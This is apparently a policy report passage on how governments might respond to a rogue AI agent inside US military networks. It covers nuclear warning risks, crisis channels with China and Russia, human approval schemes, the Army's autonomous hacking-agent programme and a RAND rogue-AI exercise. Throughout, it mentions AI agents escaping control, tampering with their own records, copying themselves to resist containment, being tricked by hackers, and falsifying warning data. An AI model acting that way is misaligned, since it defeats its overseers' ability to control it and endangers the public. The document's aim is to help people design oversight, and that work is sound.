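In an earlier, broader pledge, the United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and intelligence. The pledge does not mention AI. A similar passage was removed from an American-led declaration on military AI before publication.

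American law contains little more. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on messages from commanders and the rule that people must act to carry out a President's decision. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes two bills that had not passed when it appeared in June 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin's would ban the use of AI in a first-strike nuclear launch, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require a person to take part when AI is used in targeting and control.

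According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026), NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons, and the updated policy is meant to make AI respect operational authorities and the chain of command. Outsiders have not seen it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments still have to turn the broad principle that humans control nuclear launches into working safeguards.

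All these texts concern AI that a government chooses to use. They are meant to stop militaries from handing decisions to machines. A military can keep a promise not to do that, but the promise doesn't bind an agent that breaks in. If the agent made warning screens show missiles that didn't exist and the President ordered a strike, a person would still have made the decision and others would have carried it out, so the United States would have kept to the letter of its agreement with China.

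Human involvement has already failed to stop false information from an AI that nobody had hacked. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report that spring. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officers acted on it, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. An intruder that could edit such a report could bring two nuclear powers close to a fight without access to missile warning.

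The promises are still worth having, because if the military kept AI out of the final steps of a launch, an intruder that took over a military model could not use it to carry one out. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state planning to put AI directly into these systems. The New Republic has since found contractors advertising for engineers to bring AI to Strategic Command's work, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative says in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that the integration is under way without the safeguards to manage it.

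The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for ways AI could cause a disaster. An American review should cover AI agents that nobody installed as well as the military's own. It could begin by tracing every path a missile warning takes to the President and counting how many a single intruder could alter.

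## Talking to other governments during the crisis

Defenders would have to take some missile warning computers offline to remove the agent, and commanders might send up airborne command posts in case more computers failed. Russian and Chinese officers watch for moves like these, because a country about to attack might also cut off its networks and put its commanders in the air. Moscow and Beijing would not know about the agent unless Washington told them.

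In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert, apparently in case the exercise was cover for an attack. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed this and advised against raising the American alert in response. A secret American review later concluded that he had been right but had acted on instinct. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

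The other government may also be fighting copies of the same agent. If the agent uses an American model, Chinese investigators could trace it to an American company and suspect Washington, especially after reports that the National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's Mythos for offensive operations. American officials might suspect Beijing at the same time. If either government searched servers in the other's country to trace the agent, those searches would look like a second wave of the attack.

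### The lines that already exist

Governments reveal little about the state of their crisis lines, and some of the evidence below is several years old.

| Line | Who is at each end | What is publicly known of its condition |
|---|---|---|
| US-Russia leaders' hotline, 1963 | Staff who pass messages to the two presidents | The Kremlin's spokesman said in November 2024 that it was not in use |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1988 | Duty officers in the State Department and the Russian defence ministry | Russia used this link in November 2024 to give about 30 minutes' notice of a missile launch against Ukraine |
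| US-Russia cyber link, 2013 | A White House cyber official and a deputy head of Russia's Security Council | The American post has gone, and neither side appears to have confirmed who would answer now |
| US-China military lines | Defence chiefs and regional commanders | China refused a call in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon |
| US-China channel for AI incidents | Not announced | The two governments agreed to create it in September 2026 |
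| National cyber agencies | Technical staff, such as those at CISA and its foreign counterparts | Allies use these contacts routinely, but there is little public sign of exchanges with Russia or China |

Under the 2013 agreement between Presidents Obama and Putin, technical teams would exchange signs of attacks, the risk reduction centres would carry written questions about cyber incidents, and a secure phone line would connect the two officials in the table. The Obama administration used the risk reduction centres in October 2016 to warn Russia in writing against interfering in the election. John Bolton abolished the American official's post in 2018, and the acting national cyber director would be the natural replacement on the phone line.

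The risk reduction centres look like the best way to reach Moscow. Their officers are on duty around the clock, and the notice of November 2024 got through when the two governments were barely speaking. Relations have improved since then. According to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026), the three presidents met in China in November 2026 and announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, though they remained divided over Ukraine and Iran.

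### A new channel for AI incidents

China and the United States agreed on the AI channel during Xi's visit to Washington in September. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They had just held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term, even though Trump was publicly rejecting limits on AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

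The White House says the channel is for "SI incidents", while China's State Council says "AI incidents", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both probably mean the same thing, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and says "super intelligence" instead. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for an AI far more capable than any person, and a duty officer who read it that way could decide that the channel didn't cover a stray coding agent.

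Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks for the United States. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, he said that a dialogue there would cover AI testing methods and set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of 17 November, public statements had not specified who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Neither government appears to have confirmed since then that the line is working.

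After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement is broader than the 2024 nuclear promise, but neither would bind an AI that broke into a military network.

The Treasury is an odd choice to lead the US side of the AI dialogue with China, because the Treasury Secretary is outside the military chain of command. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported the arrangement before the first meeting. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai explains that the two countries' trade negotiators already meet often, so they offer a fairly stable route for other business. But PPD-41, the 2016 directive on cyber incidents, predates the channel. If a Chinese warning reached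 the Treasury overnight, someone would have to know to call Fort Meade, where US Cyber Command is based.

The person who answers must also understand the message. When the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the Americans treated them as a specialised discussion of security risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that unless both governments have agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response, the leaders' support "produces a channel rather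 than a process".

The military line might suit an intrusion into missile warning systems better. In September the US and Chinese militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). By mid-November disagreements inside the US administration were slowing work on the memorandum, the Russian magazine *Profil* reported, citing the South China Morning Post. Neither side appears to have announced a signing.

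### What the President could say

At 8 a.m. on the first day, the President should probably say nothing to Russia or China. The agent is in a flight-scheduling system, foreign governments can't see the effort to contain it, and a message could reveal intelligence and would alert a possible culprit that defenders have found the agent. Silence becomes riskier later, because a government that has watched unexplained American activity for a day may take the eventual explanation for a cover story. Allies on the coalition networks should hear about the agent that morning, since it may be able to reach them through American machines.

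The case for privately alerting Moscow and Beijing is much stronger by the second night, when commanders are taking warning computers offline. Both governments would then hear about the unusual moves before they had to guess at the reason. The President should not tell them which sensors are down, because a hostile government could use that information to plan an attack the United States would not see. He could say that the military is dealing with a computer intrusion, that some aircraft will take off as a precaution, and that no American forces are preparing to strike.

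The Russians might not believe a President who tells them no attack is coming, since a President planning a surprise attack would say the same. Suppose Russian analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance of an attack. If an attacker and an honest government are equally likely to send the message, their estimate should stay at 5 per cent. Suppose the United States also keeps its bombers on the ground, and the analysts think an honest government would do so 90 per cent of the time and an attacker only 10 per cent. Their estimate should then fall to about 0.6 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why the President should pair his words with something Russian satellites can check.

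If he also shares technical evidence, the other government can search its own networks and ask its companies to search theirs. Those searches could show whose agent it is, as matching credentials did for OpenAI and Hugging Face. Evidence is also more persuasive than a promise because the recipients can test it, although they may suspect the Americans planted it.

Some evidence is much safer to share than the rest. The rented server's address and a description of the agent's habits reveal little about American defences. A list of the flaws the agent used would help Chinese military hackers unless defenders had already repaired them. The Americans could send "hashes" of stolen access keys, which are scrambled versions that let someone who already has a key recognise it without revealing it to anyone else. This works for long random keys but not for weak passwords, which the recipient could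 guess and check against the hash.

The forum post *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* recommends that governments exchange limited evidence through a technical channel before anyone publicly blames a foreign actor. This is good advice, because a leader who has publicly accused China will find it hard to accept evidence that China was not responsible. Chatham House, a British think tank, wants channels that connect technical experts to policymakers, along with ready-made agreements that governments can adopt in a crisis. A prepared form listing what each side may send would spare American lawyers from having to decide during the crisis whether each detail, such as a server name, can be shared.

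Asking for joint action offers the largest benefit and carries the most risk. China could shut down copies of the agent in its own data centres, which the United States could do only by breaking into them. But to help China find those copies, the Americans would have to share information as they got it, including which copies they can't reach. Chinese officials might also suspect a pretext for inspecting their data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two countries are still arguing over AI chips and export controls. The conflict between confronting China and cooperating with it also arose in RAND's crisis exercise.

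The President could make this easier by asking each government to act only on its own territory and report what it found. He would have to accept that China might keep a copy of the agent to study, as American agencies probably would too.

### When an AI incident should become international

Governments have no agreed rule for when to tell others about an AI incident. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They drew up 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the warning systems of other fields, including public health, finance and nuclear safety. They kept the eight that mattered to the decision, had a precedent elsewhere and could work with the information available in an emergency.

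Officials would ask the eight questions in order. "Escalate" means mobilising an international response, and "alert" means sending information or offering help. The table lists the questions in shortened form and applies them to the second night of the invented intrusion.

| Question | If the answer is yes | The invented intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did an AI help cause it? | Continue | Very probably |
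| 2. Is the AI system in scope? | Continue | Yes |
| 3. Did an AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did a dangerous model's weights leak, or has an AI evaded its developer's control? | Escalate at once | Unknown until someone finds the owner |
| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | Assess the related incidents together | Perhaps, with the 2026 break-ins by test agents |
| 5. Has one type of harm reached Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? | Escalate | Probably not, if the agent has only copied files |
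| 6. Do several countries need to work together to contain it or warn others? | Escalate | Yes, if copies are running abroad |
| 7. Will permanent harm affect other countries, even if the incident is contained? | Escalate | Possibly, if stolen passwords open allied networks |
| 8. Was it a near miss that could happen elsewhere? | Alert | Yes |

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real or alleged incidents. Five, including the 2025 Claude espionage campaign, warranted escalation, two warranted an alert and three warranted neither. Ten cases are too few to show how often the method would fail, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently.

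The third question exists because waiting for proof of harm can take too long. A company may see that someone has stolen its model but be unable to see what the thief does next. The proposal also leaves out the attacker's intent, which officials can rarely establish early. International health rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. This approach suits an AI intruder well because governments could start cooperating before agreeing on whom to blame.

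Gomez and colleagues tell officials to use the worst plausible estimate when nobody knows how much of the damage is permanent. They score irreversibility, *D*, from 0 for complete recovery to 1 for no recovery. Officials score four steps in turn: stopping the harm, regaining control of the AI, restoring the technical systems and restoring society. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for that step and for both restoration steps, which depend on it. An uncontrolled AI would therefore start near the top of the scale.

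Assuming the worst makes sense when asking an ally for help, but it could cause panic in a message to a nuclear rival. American officials could use the high score to decide that they must call Moscow, then describe only what they have seen.

If an AI broke into a military network, secrecy would be the main obstacle to talking to other governments. Gomez and colleagues propose no exemption for the military, but they recognise that governments differ on this, and one of the test cases they discarded concerned the Israeli military's AI targeting systems. A military exemption might matter less than it seems, because the second question is about the AI rather than its victim. The exemption would cover the Pentagon's own agent, but a commercial agent inside SIPRNet could still qualify.

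The larger problem is that the process might never start. Gomez and colleagues expect most reports to come from AI companies and public databases. Neither would normally learn about an intrusion into a classified network, so someone in the Pentagon would have to report it voluntarily. An agreement made after the Chernobyl disaster offers a possible compromise. It requires governments to warn others about a reactor accident whose radiation could cross a border, but lets them choose whether to report one involving nuclear weapons. A similar rule for AI could require a warning about copies of the AI that had spread abroad, while letting the military keep secret which of its systems they had entered.

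### Who answers in Beijing, London and at NATO

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Chinese guidelines issued in September 2025 sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity. They divide the response into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery, the same four phases that Chinese law sets for natural disasters.

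The guidelines cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and recommend constant automated monitoring. But they are not binding, and they are written for companies that provide generative AI. Zhang and colleagues think China's existing measures deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and less with catastrophes. A Chinese officer who found an agent on a military network would get little help from them. China's four levels also do not match the American scale of 0 to 5, so a message reporting a "Level 3" incident could mislead its reader.

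Chinese regulators showed early in 2026 that they could act quickly against an AI agent. They restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in state-owned firms and government agencies after it had spread through technology companies and local governments. China's computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand a user and delete important emails or data. CNCERT's engineers would be good people for the US to send a server address to, but they can't order the Chinese military to stand down.

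Xi Jinping decides how China's military responds. He chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, including the military cyber force. Dong Jun, the Secretary of War's official counterpart, became defence minister in December 2023 without a seat on the commission, so he could pass on a warning but not decide how to respond. In January 2026 the government announced investigations into two of the commission's generals, which left Xi with only one other active member at the time. If the warning is urgent, Trump should call Xi himself while technical staff send the details separately.

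Talking to London is much easier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which has worked with its American counterpart since the 1940s. General Rudd could share evidence with people who understand it and are cleared to see it. British ministers would still have to approve operations against computers abroad, and in a grave crisis the Prime Minister would normally chair COBR, the government's emergency committee.

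NATO would take longer to decide because its 32 members must all agree, and each controls its own cyber forces. Any member can ask for urgent consultations. The allies have said they would judge case by case whether a cyberattack triggers Article 5, their promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. They would struggle to apply Article 5 to an attack by an agent that belonged to nobody. The alliance's top commander is an American general who also leads US forces in Europe, so he might learn of the intrusion through American channels hours before he was allowed to tell the other allies.

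A warning to another government may not reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia and other countries in advance. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before Russia determined that the rocket wasn't a threat. An American official who warns Moscow about unusual flights should ask for confirmation that the radar crews have been told.

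## Keeping people in charge when events outrun them

Phoning Beijing, convening the Principals Committee and consulting lawyers all take time, and an AI agent may take over most of the network before the right official decides. But defensive software that acts without human approval could cut off troops in combat or break into a neutral country's computers.

### The price of each approval

In this invented example, an intruding agent starts on one machine and doubles the number it holds every 30 minutes. An analyst can decide to cut it off after 15 minutes. A commander needs another 30 minutes to hear the case, the Secretary another hour, and the President another three hours because his advisers meet first. After *t* minutes, the agent holds 2^(*t*/30) machines. At minute 105, when the Secretary can decide, it holds 2^3.5, or about 11.

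| Who decides | Minutes since the start | Machines lost to the agent | Machines lost to a human team that doubles once a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 15 | 1.4 | 1.01 |
| Commander | 45 | 3 | 1.02 |
| Secretary | 105 | 11 | 1.05 |
| President | 285 | 720 | 1.15 |

The fractions are averages over many such intrusions. An hour's wait multiplies the loss by 4 and a three-hour wait by 64, so the agent takes nearly all of the 720 machines while the President's advisers are meeting. The human team takes a tenth of a machine during the same meeting. Officials who wrote procedures for human hackers could send hard decisions up the chain of command because little was lost while they waited.

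The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the agent doubled every four hours, waiting for the President would let it spread to only one more machine. Real agents also slow down when they run out of easy targets. In the first minutes, nobody will know how fast the agent is spreading.

Quick decisions are more likely to be wrong, so choosing who decides means weighing the harm from mistakes against the harm from delay. Suppose only one alarm in ten is real. Over ten alarms, an analyst who isolates a machine each time will take nine uncompromised machines out of service for an hour or so. If she waits for the Secretary each time, the one real intruder will take over about ten more machines, and a compromised machine is much worse than an idle one. The analyst should therefore be free to isolate machines even at this rate of false alarms.

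Delaying retaliation, by contrast, does little harm. Striking back at a government would not free any infected machines, and it would punish the culprit about as well tomorrow as today. Waiting also gives investigators time to discover that they have the wrong culprit. OpenAI needed 23 days from its first serious alert to recognise its own agents. Unlike isolating a machine by mistake, attacking an innocent country can't be undone. The President should therefore decide on retaliation himself, even though NSPM-13 lets him delegate a good deal.

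### Three ways to involve a person

Commanders can supervise their defensive software by approving each step, setting limits in advance, or letting it act while someone stands ready to stop it. Under any of these arrangements, a person can be formally responsible without affecting what happens.

Under case-by-case approval, the software proposes a step, and an officer judges the evidence and accepts or rejects the step. If the software worked as fast as the Hugging Face attackers did on their busiest day, she would get a request every 11 seconds, which would give her time to read each recommendation but not to question it. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, says an AI agent can do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). An officer with only two days to check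 that work would have to take most of it on trust.

People also tend to accept a machine's recommendations too readily, which is called automation bias. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay for the National Defense University, describes how this develops. At first the software only gathers data, and a person clearly makes the decision. Later it also filters the information and ranks the options, so the person becomes a supervisor who chooses among options the software has framed. As the software keeps performing well, people question it less. It may then report on the results of its own actions, leaving the supervisor with no independent way to learn that something went wrong. The essay is an argument, not an experiment, but it fits the case of an analyst who sees an intrusion only through an AI's summary of the logs.

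The officer needs fewer requests and a second source of information, such as a sensor the software does not control. Her superiors could also slip in false requests that a careful officer would refuse. If she approves most of those, they will know her approval adds little.

When commanders delegate with limits, they do most of their thinking before the software acts. An order might limit the target, effect and duration by letting the software isolate up to 20 flight-scheduling machines, for two hours each, until 6 p.m. on Friday. Commanders then oversee the software by choosing good limits and reading the records afterwards. This oversight becomes a formality if the limits are too loose to matter, or if staff renew the order every Friday without opening the records.

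Limits on single steps can also fail to prevent harm that many steps do together. Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, argues this in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. For example, each of 20 permitted isolations might be harmless, but all 20 together could ground an airlift. The order therefore needs a limit on the combined effect, such as a requirement to keep at least half of every base's scheduling machines running. It should also name one officer who answers for the result. Annett and Giordano warn that responsibility otherwise spreads among designers, commanders and operators until it is unclear who decided anything.

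The fastest arrangement is to let software act on its own while an operator watches and intervenes if something looks wrong. At one action every 11 seconds, an operator who takes a minute to understand the screen is five actions behind. If the software finishes before anyone can intervene, Oktenli writes, the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". The operator also has to recognise trouble, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June.

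A stop button is therefore enough only for steps that are easy to undo. In the hypothetical intrusion, software could end suspicious sessions by itself, since an innocent user can log in again. It could isolate machines under an order that sets limits, but it should need an officer's approval before disconnecting a whole base.

### The weapons directive and its gap

The Pentagon's best-known rule on human control is Directive 3000.09. Its latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or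 get its operator's input.

None of this applies to an AI agent that hacks, because the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". It gives no reason, though cyber operations already had their own approval rules. Annett and Giordano say the directive requires human involvement in all operational use of AI, which is wrong for cyber operations and too strong even for weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that "appropriate levels" has never been clearly defined.

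President Trump's June 2026 order to update the directive also requires a review every year. The order defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals". An AI agent cannot hold a place in the chain under that definition, and some person always has to answer for what it does. The update was due by 3 September, but none appears to be public as of early December, so outsiders can't tell whether hacking agents are still exempt.

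The Pentagon's largest new project on autonomy, the Autonomous Warfare Command, is unlikely to fill the gap because it is about drones and robots. Its approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces, and the department plans to send the President its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

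Deleting the exclusion would achieve less than it seems, because the directive also exempts some weapons from senior review, including those that use "non-lethal, non-kinetic force" against equipment. Lawyers could fit many hacking agents into that exception. Senior review would also be poorly suited to software that changes every week, because substantial changes to a weapon's algorithms can require another round of approvals.

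Another exception is a better model for cyber rules. A weapon can skip the senior review if it defends a base or ship against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as an operator supervises it and it fires only at objects, such as incoming missiles. Software that isolates the military's own infected machines does something similar, but software that hunts through foreign networks does not and should face the stricter process.

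Congress may act first. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would require operators to be able to supervise autonomous systems, intervene and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of how the systems choose targets, and a new database would collect failures and near misses. But these provisions centre on the use of force, and a lawyer could argue that an agent that copies or deletes files does not use force. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two thirds.

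The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles are broader and call for the ability to switch off any deployed AI system that shows unintended behaviour, which would include a hacking agent. But congressional auditors reported in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's guidelines closely, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

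### The Army's hacking agents

The Army is meanwhile buying the kind of software that the directive leaves out. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes Army Cyber Command documents about the ECHOTRIBBLE programme. In them, the command asks for agents that find their own way through a network, identify targets and "neutralize" them. The programme focuses mainly on offensive missions, and neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it.

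Much of the plan was already public. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found a page on the website of the Army's partner organisation specifying that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on networks with no outside connection. In an example from the Army's slides, the software reaches a laptop, finds the other devices nearby and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. Companies submitted 65 proposals, and on 8 October the Army chose one from a company it has not named. The slides schedule delivery of a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. The Army had not yet awarded the contract in October, so spring 2027 is more likely.

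The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes an earlier, slower Army Cyber Command plan in which "semi-autonomous" agents would arrive by 2033.

Eubank's public statements are more cautious than the ECHOTRIBBLE documents. In a speech reported in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*, he said that people were still responsible for all risk and that his command had not "turned any agents loose". In October he told an Army conference that a person was involved in all the agents' work. A board at his headquarters watches agents do routine tasks and decides which of those tasks they may do unsupervised. Both accounts can be accurate, because Eubank was describing agents already at work and ECHOTRIBBLE is still in development. The agent teams also check in with a human team every day. These daily check-ins may catch bad habits, but an intruder that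 doubles every half-hour would double 48 times between them.

The pressure for more autonomy comes from defence as well as attack. Eubank told reporters that the biggest of 19 lessons from an Army exercise on AI was the need to settle how much risk to accept from agents. Breaking Defense took him to mean that against a fast enough attack, the military might have to let agents make some high-stakes decisions alone. Another effort, Project Griffin, aims to let detection agents respond to an intrusion together with an operator, and "perhaps in the future even autonomously", the Army official Brandon Pugh told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. Pugh acknowledged that questions of law and policy remain unanswered. An Army official called the Hugging Face attack a "reality check", according to DefenseScoop.

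Researchers warn that the government's own agents could escape. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving AI systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous", because such systems have already attacked unintended targets. Krueger campaigns for a halt to AI development, but the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic support this warning.

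Just Security lists three ways operators could lose control: the agent pursues the wrong goal, an enemy takes it over, or several agents go wrong together. A stray agent could disrupt other American cyber operations. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar add that such agents can copy themselves and hide in many places at once, and so resist containment in ways no physical weapon can. The Army's slides describe a modest version of that ability, with copies for the iPad and the desktop.

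Researchers at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point share some of this concern. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues write that the technology is changing faster than the means of using it responsibly, and they call the result a "control deficit".

No public evidence shows that a military agent has escaped, and the Army may have safeguards it does not discuss. It did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026). For companies that hack on the government's behalf, Just Security recommends realistic tests on closed networks, a built-in means of shutdown and records that nobody can alter. These measures suit soldiers equally well. An agent that copies itself should also have an expiry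 time built into every copy, because nobody can send a stop order to a copy on an isolated network.

### Recognising one's own agent

A stray American agent inside a military network would look much like a foreign one, and even an obedient agent might. Army Cyber Command has a team of about ten people, Task Force Lexington, that builds agents to hunt for intruders on the Pentagon's network, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. A hunting agent has to search other people's machines with powerful credentials, as an intruder does.

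Air forces faced a similar problem and fitted their aircraft with transponders, which answer a coded radio challenge. Each American agent could likewise sign its commands with a secret key, and defenders could check the signature against a register of the agent's task, permitted networks and expiry date. A valid signature on the wrong network would indicate a stray agent or a stolen key. A missing signature would prove much less, because a contractor's agent would not have one, and an agent that had begun tampering with its records, as OpenAI's did, might stop signing its commands.

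People running a secret offensive operation may not want to list their agent in a register that hundreds of defenders can read. The register could show only "ours" or "not ours" and a duty officer's phone number. Staff at Fort Meade would then know whom to call without learning the operation's purpose.

Commanders could also pause all American agents in the affected area for a few minutes to see whether the activity stopped. One pause would prove little, because an enemy's agent could go quiet at the same moment and a stray American agent might ignore the order. Several pauses at random times would be better evidence, but each should be brief because it would leave the network without its own agents' protection.

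An American agent can also be doing an enemy's work. If an enemy tricked an Army agent as hackers tricked Claude in 2025, the agent's signature would still be genuine. Defenders should therefore contain a misbehaving agent just as fast when it carries an American signature, and use the signature only to work out whom to call. Senator Ruben Gallego raised a related concern in a June letter to Secretary Hegseth, asking whether the Pentagon had assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons (Gallego, 2026).

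### Authority that lapses

Oktenli proposes that the system wait for a fixed time before a high-stakes action and abandon the action if nobody with authority has approved it by then. A mechanism outside the AI model would enforce the wait, preferably with hardware that the model doesn't control. Otherwise, an attacker who can mislead the model about its task could convince it that it had permission.

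How much approval the system needs would depend on the target. It might gather more data by itself, for example, but need a person's explicit consent for a strike near civilian infrastructure. If its data looked unreliable, it would have to turn to a person sooner. Oktenli wants operators to see only four possible outcomes: the system acts, hands the decision to a person, holds or aborts.

In the hypothetical intrusion, the defending software might propose disabling the rented server abroad. The request would go to the Secretary with a deadline and would expire if he could not be reached in time. The software would then have to submit a new request with fresh evidence. The expiry would prevent him from approving an old request hours later, when the server might be rented to another customer.

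The rule conflicts with the plans for ECHOTRIBBLE. An agent on an isolated network can't ask anybody for approval, so it would have to abandon every high-stakes step. Commanders could give it permission before it left, but that would be a delegation, and they could not narrow the permission if circumstances changed.

The main objection is that doing nothing can also be disastrous. An intruder might be falsifying data that aircraft in flight rely on. If the software asks to take the system offline and the commander does not answer, the request lapses, and two aircraft could collide. An intelligent intruder could also disable the defence without attacking it, by delaying the messages that carry requests so that every request lapses.

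Part of Oktenli's answer is that the rule mainly concerns irreversible actions against live targets, so software could still isolate infected machines under an order from their commander. Requests should also travel over a separate network and pass to a deputy before they expire. But these measures don't resolve the aircraft example, where either shutting the system down or leaving it on could kill people. Commanders have to choose in advance what happens if nobody answers, and the right choice depends on the system.

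| Proposed action | If nobody with authority answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| End a suspicious session | Do it | The user can log in again |
| Isolate a flight-scheduling machine | Do it and keep asking | Every half-hour of waiting doubles the loss |
| Take flight data offline with aircraft in the air | Follow the commander's earlier choice | Either course could kill people |
| Take a missile-warning sensor offline | Leave it on and mark its data as suspect | The President may need it within minutes |
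| Disable a server abroad | Drop the request | Defenders can usually block the server instead |
| Retaliate against a government | Drop the request | Delay costs little and a mistake could start a war |

The briefing's figures support the last row. With a 40 per cent chance that a foreign state was responsible, retaliating by default would make sense only if the harm it prevented were at least one and a half times the harm of attacking an innocent country. Since the President could still retaliate the next day, acting without him would prevent very little harm.

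For the aircraft, the commander should compare the two dangers before the crisis. If pilots can land safely using radio and their own instruments, the better default is to shut off the false data. If they are flying through fog over mountains and depend on the system, the software should warn them that the data may be false and leave the system running until they land.

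## Writing and rehearsing the plan beforehand

A commander whose aircraft are flying through fog has no time to work out whether to shut off their data. Somebody has to make that choice in advance, write it down and practise it with the people who will carry it out. As of early December 2026, the US government does not appear to have published a plan for responding to an AI agent in its military networks. But several organisations have rehearsed similar crises, and researchers have proposed what a plan should contain.

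### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The fullest public account of such a rehearsal comes from RAND, which ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions that required no preparation from players. The players acted as members of the Principals Committee, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. After an expert briefed them, they had to recommend a course of action to the President. The game stopped there, so nobody had to make the President's decision.

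RAND counted 50 participants: 7 current or former senior officials, 10 current or former government staff and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between runs. In the third run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior, while all 11 players in the fourth had worked in government.

In the first turn, a massive cyberattack had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators had established that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world, taking over factories and not communicating with anyone.

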